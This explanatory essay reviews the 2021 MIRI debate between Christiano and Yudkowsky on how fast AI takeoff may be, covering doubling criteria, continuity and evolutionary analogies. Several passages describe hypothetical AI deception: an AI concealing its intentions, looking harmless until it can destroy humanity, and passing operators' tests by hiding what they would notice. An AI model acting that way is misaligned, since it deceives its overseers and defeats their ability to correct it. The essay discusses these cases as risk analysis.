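# Takeoff Speed in the 2021 MIRI Conversations

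## The conversations, the people and the 2018 essay in dispute

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about how long it will last. Some expect years of visible, accelerating change, while others expect a decisive step that takes days or less, in a world that until then looks much like today's. In September 2021, two of the best-known people in the field, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated this in a chat channel. Christiano expected years of acceleration and Yudkowsky expected a sudden step. Several colleagues joined in over the following weeks.

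CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety center, distinguishes takeoff speed from timelines. Timelines concern when advanced AI will arrive, while takeoff speed concerns what happens afterwards. A person can expect a late and sudden takeoff, or an early and gradual one, without contradiction.

Both men were talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. Much of their disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the loop with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. A system like Codex speeds up AI research a little, a smarter one speeds it up more, and an autonomous system near human level does the vast majority of the work, so the late stages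 go by much faster than the early ones. FOOM is Yudkowsky's word for the extreme case, an AI that improves itself to superhuman power within a very short time. The idea predates the word. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, started from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

An earlier round of the dispute took place in late 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) retells it, starts with an AI that is better than people at building AIs. It builds a smarter one, and so on, until within weeks or even hours some system is able to take over the world. Hanson expected AI to advance domain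 by domain, without one system suddenly pulling far ahead. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a live rematch in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014. Hanson also thought the first AIs would be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has moved much faster than brain uploading. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* described the "gradualist torch" as having passed to Christiano.

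### The 2021 chats

MIRI hosted the conversations on Discord, a chat service, from September 5 to November 27, 2021. The published logs are lightly edited. According to the preface to the first log, by Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editors corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, added links and paragraph breaks, moved some messages for clarity, and left out the names of people who did not want to appear. Rob Bensinger edited and posted the series, with formatting help from Matthew Graves (Bensinger, *2021 MIRI Conversations*). MIRI began publishing the logs in November 2021 and released the first one on takeoff on November 22 (MIRI, 2021). It released the last four at the end of February 2022 and announced a public question session on the forum LessWrong, which took place on March 2.

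Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Bensinger represented MIRI's view, and Soares moderated the opening exchange. Christiano had recently left OpenAI. Filan (2021) introduces him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. He was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Carl Shulman worked. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, Rohin Shah at DeepMind and Richard Ngo at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who contributed comments and a written reply, was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy.

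Six of the twelve logs are about takeoff. The other six are mainly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The dates below come from MIRI's index.

| Chat dates in 2021 | Main speakers | Topic | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 5–12 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How hard alignment is | Alignment |
| Sep 14 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Gains in AI capability | Alignment |
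| Sep 14–15 | Christiano, Yudkowsky | The essay "Takeoff Speeds" | Takeoff |
| Sep 18–20 | Soares, Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How an AGI would think | Alignment |
| Sep 20–21 | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | AI progress | Takeoff |
| Sep 21–22 | Shulman, Yudkowsky | AI progress, trends, economic effects | Takeoff |
| Sep 22–24 | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Early prototypes, concrete predictions | Takeoff |
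| Sep 23–Oct 2 | Many | Technology forecasting and gradualism | Takeoff |
| Sep 25 | Ngo and others | Ngo's view of alignment | Alignment |
| Oct 4 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Scientific reasoning | Alignment |
| Oct 19–Nov 27 | Christiano, Yudkowsky | AI predictions, human intelligence | Takeoff |
| Nov 6–14 | Shah, Yudkowsky | Alignment failures | Alignment |

The division is rough. The September 14 log on capability gains, for instance, opens with Ngo's complaint about how Yudkowsky's early writing handled recursive self-improvement. The series also includes two essays on timelines. One is a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacks Cotra's method of forecasting AGI from comparisons with biology, and the other is Karnofsky's reply.

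Yudkowsky warned that he looks evasive in the early parts of the logs, because he had come with points to make, while Ngo wanted to ask questions. He also asked people not to report any one argument as his "main" one, since what he argued depended on where the other person was stuck. This makes his position harder to state precisely than that of Christiano, who had written his out three years earlier.

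The AI of September 2021 was modest by later standards, and ChatGPT was more than a year away. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before, was trained to continue text and, as a by-product, could do many kinds of written tasks. Codex had come out that summer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins well enough, in Yudkowsky's opinion, to start replacing other methods. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the value of these systems. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared at a surprisingly high level, though he had not tried it, while Christiano called it a radically better demonstration than its predecessors but still not useful. Christiano estimated that the world spent something like $10 billion a year on AI research and development.

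### Christiano's essay and Yudkowsky's commentary

The essay in dispute is *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), a blog post published on February 24, 2018. Christiano argues that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In his view, a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger effect sooner, because the systems that come before superintelligence are already transforming the world.

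Christiano's basic argument has two steps. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That slightly worse AI would itself transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. If both steps hold, growth cannot go from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through something like 30%. Most of the essay then responds to arguments for a fast takeoff. The list below gives each argument, with his reply after the colon.

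- A small biological change made humans vastly more powerful than chimpanzees: evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers will be trying to make AI useful.
- Someone will hit on AGI while building something else: people will see AGI coming and invest heavily in it.
- A single missing insight, a "secret sauce", separates today's AI from AGI: technologies have seldom worked like that, and AGI gives no special reason to expect it.
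- AI becomes vastly stronger on crossing a threshold of universality, beyond which it can learn anything given time: if universality is so helpful, designers will sacrifice cost and speed to get it early.
- Understanding of the world may "click" all at once: Christiano did not yet follow this argument and was unsure there was anything in it.
- Weak AI will spread so slowly that powerful AI overtakes it: between the slow systems and the fast ones will come systems that take an intermediate time to deploy.
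- An AI that can improve itself will race ahead: before an AI that is great at self-improvement there will be a mediocre one.
- A single training run can turn a poor system into an excellent one within days: before anyone can train a really powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one.
- Output will jump when the last human leaves the process: by then the humans will be adding a modest improvement, not holding everything up.

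Christiano answered the suggestion that these arguments might be weak individually but strong together by saying that each is perfectly consistent with continuous acceleration, so none of them undermines it at all. But a fact can be consistent with two hypotheses and still favor one, if it was more likely under that one, and several such facts can add up. Christiano needs to show that the chimpanzee case and the rest are about as likely on the continuous view as on the sudden one.

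Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay. On September 14, Yudkowsky spent about four and a half hours responding live, pasting in passages and writing his objections under them. This commentary makes up the first half of the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that the first step of the basic argument was true "in some sense" but objected to the second on three grounds. First, a precursor with nearly all of a technology need not have nearly all of its ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. Second, the world has thresholds. An AI that can hide 95% of its intentions has reason to wait, while one that can hide all of them has reason to strike. Third, a self-improving AI can edit and copy itself in ways that human experience offers no guide to.

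Yudkowsky also objected to the essay's structure. He complained that it treats smooth change as the default, casts doubt on the exceptions one at a time, and then returns to the default, and that somebody could write a mirror-image essay that did the same for sudden change. This is a fair criticism of the argument's form, but it doesn't show which default is right. His commentary is bitter in places. He thought GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had already refuted Hanson, saw Hanson's reasoning again in Christiano's essay, and wrote near the end that he had no energy "left for calm arguments".

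Christiano joined the channel that evening. He said Yudkowsky's views had done badly as predictions of 2015 to 2020, and he offered to bet about 2025. They talked until after midnight, spending much of the time trying to find something they would forecast differently.

In that exchange, Christiano argued that AI would grow more useful by small steps in one domain after another, until it contributed as much to AI progress as human researchers did. He estimated the pace from that crossover point by asking how long AI would take to double its impact, and guessed about a year, not weeks. The next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. AI would therefore overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, before it could double its ability in ten seconds. He also expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by then, which would leave few giant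 improvements for one team to find. Before any system could FOOM in a day, he argued, an earlier one would already have done it in a month. But if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research until late in the day, and then suddenly started, he thought the takeoff would probably be hard.

Yudkowsky replied that human evolution shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. Somebody may find the equivalent for AI, which he called "the real core of generality", before shallower systems have spread through the economy. It might be a small team with an odd prototype, working away from most of the investment, as the Wright brothers did. Such a system could grow much stronger by running on more computers or by rebuilding itself. Earlier AI would have had little effect on economic growth, because regulation and slow adoption hold most improvements back, and the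 world economy would stay on trend until the end. Yudkowsky did not claim to know that events must go this way. He could imagine AGI emerging from the middle of a crowded, well-funded industry, but he refused to accept that as the starting assumption.

### Why the answer matters for safety work

The most obvious thing at stake is how much warning people will get. If Christiano is right, governments and companies will watch AI change the economy for some years before it becomes powerful enough to escape their control, and safety researchers can plan on an alarmed public and attentive officials. If Yudkowsky is right, safety researchers have to prepare while most people see no reason to. Yudkowsky doubted in any case that warning would do much good, pointing out that governments had a long and visible warning in Covid-19 and did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

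Takeoff speed also determines how much anyone can learn from mistakes. In a gradual takeoff, researchers can test alignment methods on systems a little weaker than the dangerous ones, see what fails, and fix it while failures are still survivable. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the dangerous part has to go right "on the very first try". An AI may also pass its operators' tests because it knows enough to avoid whatever they would notice.

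Takeoff speed also affects how many parties matter. If a single project leaps far ahead, its safety practices may determine the outcome, so much depends on who runs it. A slower takeoff is more likely to leave many companies and states with similarly powerful systems, in which case safety depends on regulation, treaties and competitive pressure. This case is not clearly easier, because careful developers would have to keep up with careless ones. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his best case was a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have AGI, and that someone would have to use that time to stop others from destroying the world with it.

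Yudkowsky thought takeoff speed made little difference to the outcome. He said that even if AI doubled the world economy over four years, as Christiano's criterion requires, everyone would still die. When told that Yudkowsky might not win a bet until six months before the end, Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months.

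## What "slow", "fast" and "continuous" takeoff meant

### The doubling criterion

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. In a fast takeoff, the decisive change comes without a four-year doubling first.

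The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which output at least doubled, unless the economy had been shrinking.

At a constant growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years:

| Growth per year | Time to double |
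|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano put current world economic growth at 3–4% a year, and the highest recent figure he cited was 5.5%, for 2006–07 (Yudkowsky and Christiano). His "slow" takeoff requires growth to average 19% a year for four years, which is far beyond anything on record for the world economy. He guessed that AI that could bring 100% growth would come years, rather than months or decades, after AI that could bring 50%. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, so Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

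AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether world economic output had ever broken the criterion by doubling in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably also broke the criterion between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution counts as slow under the criterion. The estimates for such early dates are very rough, and Christiano doubted them. But he withdrew an earlier remark that his threshold would break any plausible historical precedent, and instead compared it to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

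Any sharp cutoff between slow and fast takeoff will classify some nearly identical futures differently. Suppose the economy grows by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years and then by 100%. Output rises by 94% over the first four years, just short of doubling, so the takeoff is fast. If the first four growth rates are instead 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%, output rises by 118% over those years and the takeoff is slow.

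AI can also improve at a steady rate and still fail the test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. The AI part may grow much faster, but from so small a base that it barely affects the total until it is about to dominate. Christiano replied with a borderline case that only just counts as slow. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. In the four years before that, AI output went from about 1% to 100% of human output, so the total nearly doubled, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling.

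If AI output quadruples every year instead, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 50% to 200% of human output. The total grew by only about half in the preceding four years, so this takeoff is fast. Christiano thought AI output was already more than tripling every year. He still expected the real takeoff to be slower than the model's, mainly because people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone. He also thought that whether the takeoff counted as fast or slow might depend on how AI research was valued.

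### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky complained that the essay misdescribed his side as predicting a jump from 3% growth to 3,000%. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no period of 3,000% growth in between. He was happy to argue about the criterion if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as a one-year doubling. On that reading, he thought it overwhelmingly likely that no four-year doubling would come first. Without that condition, there might never be a one-year doubling, and the criterion would give no clear answer in the case that worried him.

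He also objected to the essay's claim that a slower takeoff means faster progress, with AI having large effects sooner. He called this disingenuous because it holds the date of superintelligence fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect large effects to be further in the future. On his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top afterwards.

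Each graph is correct under its own assumption about when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives on the same date either way, the slow curve is higher at every point before then, as Astral Codex Ten later observed. If the slow path also takes longer, Yudkowsky's graph is correct. His graph better matched the two men's forecasts, since Christiano expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did. But a gradual takeoff need not come late, because useful early AI could speed up the research.

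His other objection was that some step in a technology's development is always continuous, and this tells you little about its effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical at the University of Chicago, the pile of material was almost critical but gave no useful power. A reactor's output depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Suppose a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons. After 5,000 generations, about 7 are left if the factor is 0.999, and there are about 148,000 if it is 1.001. So even when the factor rises smoothly, the output can change enormously within a tiny range of values.

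In Yudkowsky's case of the AI that hides its intentions, by contrast, the jump comes from the AI's own decision. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing bides its time, and it may exist just two hours before one that can hide everything. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar example in which an AI's IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and the AI needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to look harmless for a year. Its abilities grow smoothly throughout, while the people watching it see little change and then a catastrophe.

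The reactor example shows that thresholds exist, but not that AI has one in the relevant place. A nearly critical pile is useless as a power source, whereas a nearly competent programmer can still do plenty of paid work. The concealment case is harder for Christiano to answer, because heavy investment in AI doesn't make the AI's incentives change more gradually. But that case requires the AI to get through a stage of clumsy concealment without alarming anyone. Yudkowsky thought it would, because he expected operators to see an early system avoiding actions they disliked and conclude that it was well behaved.

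### Four things that may be continuous

Some of the confusion in the debate came from the word "continuous", which the participants applied to at least four different things.

One kind of continuity is in the ideas, components, computing power and money that go into an AI. Yudkowsky had granted this kind, and Christiano said he had no strong view about whether some earlier system would contain 90% of the final technology. Christiano did have a view about money, and said he would move towards Yudkowsky's position if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

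To measure capability, Christiano suggested tracking how fast Go programs' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rises with time or research spending. He also proposed measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. When Christiano asked whether one could compare the rate of AI progress from year to year, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of that graph would be.

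Takeoff can also be continuous in usefulness, meaning what an AI can do for people and what they would pay for it. Christiano's basic argument depends on this kind of continuity, and Yudkowsky's point about precursors addressed it.

Finally, "continuous" can describe effects on the world, such as economic growth, military power or deaths. The labels are misleading here, because the economy Yudkowsky predicted was smoother than Christiano's until the very end. Yudkowsky thought that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, and that only a very powerful AGI could ignore the forces holding it there. In the comments on the log, he summarized his view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Christiano, who was considered the gradualist, predicted that growth would visibly depart from its trend.

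Alexander illustrates how an AI's capability can grow at a steady rate while its effects on society arrive suddenly. In his example, an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about an improvement on some benchmark, while in the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Anyone who later found the right measure would see the same rate of progress throughout.

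The example is artificial, since IQ is not a quantity that can meaningfully triple, but it explains why both men could cite the same history as support for their views. It does not specify how useful the AI was at 66. If that system could already do a large share of people's work, there was a year of obvious warning. When a similar argument came up over scores for predicting text, Christiano offered to forecast gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or any other measurable effect Yudkowsky chose, so he was not relying on a convenient measure.

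### The odds in 2021

Christiano was less confident than the label "slow takeoff" suggests. In the comments on the published log, he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own criterion, leaving roughly 70% for a slow one or none at all. He gave only 10–20% to what he called the crazier kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined, so a good part of his probability for a fast takeoff lay in futures that narrowly miss the four-year doubling. He later raised the 30% to 40–50%, but still placed nearly all of it close to the boundary between slow and fast.

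Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the study by AI Impacts, gave the reverse odds, 30% slow and 70% fast, using the words in their intuitive sense. He said his figure for a fast takeoff would be more like 85% by Christiano's criterion.

He made that adjustment because of a comment by Bensinger, who had set out why he thought Yudkowsky would put a slow takeoff far below 30%. The criterion is a conjunction of many conditions:

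- There has to be a year in which output doubles, and a four-year doubling before it.
- AI short of superintelligence has to be capable enough to double the economy, without leading to superintelligence in under four years.
- Superintelligence must not arrive within those four years by some other route.
- Researchers have to choose to build this intermediate AI, and businesses have to use it for a wide range of large economic gains.
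- Regulators have to let them.

Yudkowsky affirmed the account. It is a good reason to doubt that the world will meet this particular criterion, but most outcomes look unlikely when presented as a long list of conditions, and the conditions here are not independent. If AI were good enough to double the economy, businesses would be very keen to use it and governments would face strong pressure to allow it. Bensinger's argument is also better evidence against the criterion than against gradual progress in AI, since strict regulation could prevent a four-year doubling even if AI improved as smoothly as Christiano expected.

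Kokotajlo's other reason concerned dates. He calculated that if human-level AI arrived in 2030, a slow takeoff would require output to double over 2025–2028 and again in 2029, and growth should probably have been accelerating already in 2021. He saw no sign of this, and no such doubling was under way in late 2026. Faced with this tension, Kokotajlo mostly gave up the slow takeoff, and said that Christiano and Cotra mostly gave up the early date instead. He also thought output was the wrong thing to watch, because he expected humanity to lose its chance to influence the outcome before growth picked up.

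### The dispute over the terms

Readers objected to the word "slow" as soon as the essay appeared in 2018. One said it brought to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary written for a competition at Berkeley, calls the two camps gradualists and catastrophists. These names avoid "slow", but "catastrophist" suggests someone who expects disaster, which Christiano also worried about.

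In 2023 Tom Davidson, who had built an economic model of takeoff, called "slow takeoff" a misnomer. Astral Codex Ten illustrated the problem using the example of Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but very steep.

Raemon's 2024 LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticized the term most directly. Raemon had long assumed that a "slow" takeoff meant one that took more calendar time, and thought this misunderstanding had caused a lot of wasted argument. A smooth takeoff might well finish sooner, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout. Policymakers who heard "slow" would think they had more time than they did. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or else "soft" and "hard", and rejected "continuous" and "discontinuous" only because people would not put up with the extra syllables.

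Some replies to Raemon's post showed that new adjectives would not settle the matter. One commenter cared mainly about the time between the first AI that can transform the economy and the first that is superhuman in general, and pointed out that this period can be short even if progress is smooth. Suppose training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 computing operations and training a superintelligence takes 10^34. Developers who keep adding computing power might cross that gap in a year without any sudden jump in progress. Another commenter preferred to drop the paired labels, name a starting point and an end point, and estimate the time between them. This commenter cared most about the interval from when senior officials start taking the prospect of AGI seriously to when AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to.

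A later reviewer agreed with Raemon's complaint but had always taken "fast" to mean a steep curve, and so read even the post's title differently from its author. The reviewer wanted a phrase like "slow doubling before faster doubling", which is nearly Christiano's original criterion.

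## The evidence from evolution: chimpanzees and humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. The two species have very similar bodies and genes, but only humans do mathematics, build nuclear reactors and fly to the Moon. Yudkowsky returned to this comparison throughout the logs because he thought it showed that a small change to a mind can have enormous effects.

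### Yudkowsky's argument

He made the argument at greatest length in his commentary on Christiano's essay, in the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano. It has four steps:

1. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it added fairly few between the common ancestor and modern humans.
2. Those few changes made humans competent in a huge number of domains at once, including many, such as metallurgy and nuclear physics, that none of their ancestors had ever faced.
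3. So a small change in the design of a mind can make it vastly more general.
4. AI researchers may come across such a change, and if they do, their system's abilities will widen very quickly.

Selection favored human brains that were good at chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. Much later, the same kind of brain turned out to be able to build a nuclear plant. He used "the core of generality" to mean whatever made this possible, a way of thinking that works in almost every domain once a mind has it. He told Karnofsky that this core starts working when enough pieces come together. He also thought the jump could be sharper for AI than for humans, because once researchers have a working artificial mind, they can build one 100 times larger by using 100 times as many processors, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast.

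The first step is less certain than it sounds. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 35 million single letters. Most of those differences probably do nothing, but nobody has a reliable count of the ones that matter for thinking. "Few" has to mean few compared with everything that goes into a primate brain. In that sense the claim is very likely true, because seven million years is a short time for evolution to redesign a brain.

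### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that natural selection was not selecting for technology or science. A chimpanzee's success depends mostly on other things, so there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better engineers but that there was no selection pressure to produce. AI developers want useful systems, so they will make the easy improvements early, and no large stock of them will be left for one project to find. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs better products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

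Christiano also said that the prior probability of his story limits how much anyone can learn about intelligence from the human case. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at human history, that even if intelligence improves smoothly when somebody works on it, there is a 25% chance that evolution would neglect the relevant abilities and then suddenly stumble on them. A sudden rise then has at least a 25% chance even if intelligence improves smoothly. If a sudden rise were certain given a core of generality, seeing one would favor a core of generality by at most 4 to 1. A person who began with 10% confidence in a core of generality should therefore end with no more than 31%.

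Yudkowsky objected that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often deserve a low prior. If the neglect story had only a 2% chance of being true, the limit would be 50 to 1, which would barely constrain anyone's conclusions. But the story seems considerably more plausible than that, because most animals would gain little from abstract thought and chimpanzees do not depend on engineering to survive.

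Yudkowsky conceded that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it. He thought MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, and GPT-3 already showed a strange, shallow kind of generality. But he argued that the human case still shows what designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that the path to humans did not pass through creatures that were 95% as general and had 10% of the impact. He thought that expecting AI to pass through such a stage, and to stay there long enough to double the world economy, was asking for "a specific miracle".

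He also thought Christiano was probably right that general AI would first appear in a weak form, below human level, because designers would want generality early. He denied that this would make the takeoff slow, because the developers might then give the weak system 100 times more computing power. It might also have skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code or mastering Go in a day. This is a better argument than the comparison with chimpanzees alone, but it depends mostly on facts about computers rather than evolution.

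Christiano's reply also has a weakness, because developers can only take easy gains that they can see. In the November log, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this using the example of cheetahs. Yudkowsky used the letter G for whatever human brains produce that other brains mostly do not. A small amount of G is worth little, and as recently as 1,000 years ago humans could not outrun a cheetah. An investor who wanted faster cheetahs would have studied falcons and ignored humans until very late. Similarly, money might go to specialized AI while the line of research leading to AGI stayed small and unprofitable.

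Christiano replied that outrunning a cheetah corresponds to an AGI working as a better robot, but he cared about when AI could replace the people who design robots, and above all the people who design AI. Evolution has no parallel to this, because early humans could not help natural selection produce better humans. An AI that was a mediocre AI researcher would be extremely valuable long before AI was good at everything else. This seems right, provided that the AI systems leading to AGI go through a mediocre stage long enough for people to use them.

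He admitted that human evolution, in which one species took over while its competitors were tens of millions of years behind, looked more like Yudkowsky's picture than his own. But unlike species, companies can raise money together, hire from one another and copy what works.

### Seven million years as one year of AI research

Alexander tried to turn the analogy into a number. He counted evolution from the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, and AI from 1955, when researchers proposed the Dartmouth conference that gave the field its name. The seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are 1.4% of that evolutionary history. AI was 67 years old when he wrote, and 1.4% of 67 years is a little over 11 months, so by this analogy AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, so this would be a fast takeoff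 by Christiano's criterion.

Alexander called the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", since it assumes that evolution and AI research move at the same relative speed. Nothing requires them to. The answer also depends heavily on when the evolutionary clock starts:

| Start of the evolutionary clock | Years ago | Seven million years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| First life | About 4 billion | 6 weeks |
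| Cambrian period | 500 million | 11 months |
| First primates | About 65 million | 7 years |

None of these starting points is obviously wrong, and they imply takeoffs ranging from very fast to slow enough that there might be time for a four-year doubling. The clock also counts every year of AI research equally, even though the field had far more people, money and computing power in 2022 than in 1960.

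### Brain size or brain design

In the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra asked Yudkowsky what he would think if the difference between chimpanzees and humans turned out to be mostly brain size. He said that would be a very different world, and that intelligence would be less frightening if evolution had simply added more of the same material with predictable returns.

Alexander wrote that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans, yet only the second increase led to world conquest. Published estimates are about 6.4 billion neurons for the rhesus monkey, 28 billion for the chimpanzee and 86 billion for humans, so the factors are closer to four and three. His point still holds, but it can support either side. The brain grew by similar steps, as Christiano would expect, but one step mattered far more than the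 other, which supports the opposing view.

Yudkowsky objected to the size theory because, if size were enough, other animals should have evolved high intelligence long before humans did. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours. Large dinosaurs could have supported a bigger brain more easily than an ape could, because it would have used a smaller share of their energy. He concluded that primates had better algorithms, which made extra neurons worth the energy they used.

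Christiano thought the main difference between chimpanzees and humans was size, or a continuation of changes already under way in primates. Chimpanzees are exceptionally clever animals, and it would be an odd coincidence if humans owed their abilities to something unrelated. He also pointed to birds, which do a lot of thinking with small brains that use little energy. Evolution does not give every animal all the intelligence its body could support, so the stupidity of dinosaurs proves little.

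Carl Shulman, who joined the series that Ngo and Yudkowsky had begun, added more detail on the biology. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, probably to control the trunk. The human cerebral cortex weighs half as much as the elephant's but has three times as many neurons. Primates also pack neurons unusually densely. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 40 times heavier. In primates the exponent is about 1.1, so the brain is only about 13 times heavier. Shulman suggested that the innovation in primates and birds might be in hardware rather than software.

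He also thought elephants and whales had less to gain from being clever. He noted that among people, the correlation between IQ and job performance may be 0.6 for scientists and only 0.2 for simple manual work, and an animal without hands might gain even less. Within our own species, though, brain volume correlates with cognitive ability at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so it accounts for roughly 9–16% of the variation. He leaned towards the size theory but did not think anyone had cleanly proved it.

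More recent biology mostly supports Christiano's view. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Some of the few genes known to be unique to humans, such as ARHGAP11B, increase production of the cells that become cortical neurons. Yudkowsky cited the rapid growth of the prefrontal cortex as evidence of redesign, but biologists disagree about whether it grew disproportionately. The answer depends partly on whether they measure volume or count neurons.

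Fossils also fill in much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Australopithecines walked upright more than three million years ago with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo erectus*, whose brain was between a chimpanzee's and ours in size, spread across Africa and Asia and lasted for well over a million years. The gap between living apes and living humans looks so wide partly because the intermediate species have died out. But none of them had close to a tenth of our present impact, so the fossils don't undermine Yudkowsky's point about impact.

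By the end of this exchange, the two positions were closer than they had seemed. Yudkowsky thought that 95% of what made humans different was probably already present in the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. Cotra concluded that if the great innovation came somewhere between dinosaurs and early primates, and growth accounted for most of the rest, then the equivalent in AI might be neural networks or backpropagation, the standard method of training them, both of which researchers found decades ago. The human case gives no reason to expect another innovation of that size, and this weakens the argument for a sudden takeoff more than anything else in the discussion of brains.

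### Culture

Humans had brains of roughly modern size for a few hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and most of the growth in human power came after farming began, about 12,000 years ago. On Alexander's clock, those 12,000 years last 14 hours. That period looks like FOOM, but the main change was in the knowledge that people inherited from one another, and the brain stayed almost the same.

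In a group discussion that included Ngo and Yudkowsky, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn described one way to divide the two camps. One side thinks evolution stumbled on the core of general reasoning. The other thinks human brains passed a threshold that let culture accumulate, which eventually made spaceships possible. Ngo had moved towards the second view. In his log with Yudkowsky, he said he had found the evolutionary argument fairly compelling until he thought about the details. He thought the human takeoff came partly from a sharp cultural shift, and he did not expect one when training an AI.

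There is good evidence that culture matters this much. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success*, describes experiments in which toddlers do about as well as apes on most mental tests but are far better at learning from others. Cultural accumulation also seems to have started gradually. The archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault measured the complexity of stone tools over 3.3 million years and concluded in 2024 that knowledge had begun to build up across generations by about 600,000 years ago.

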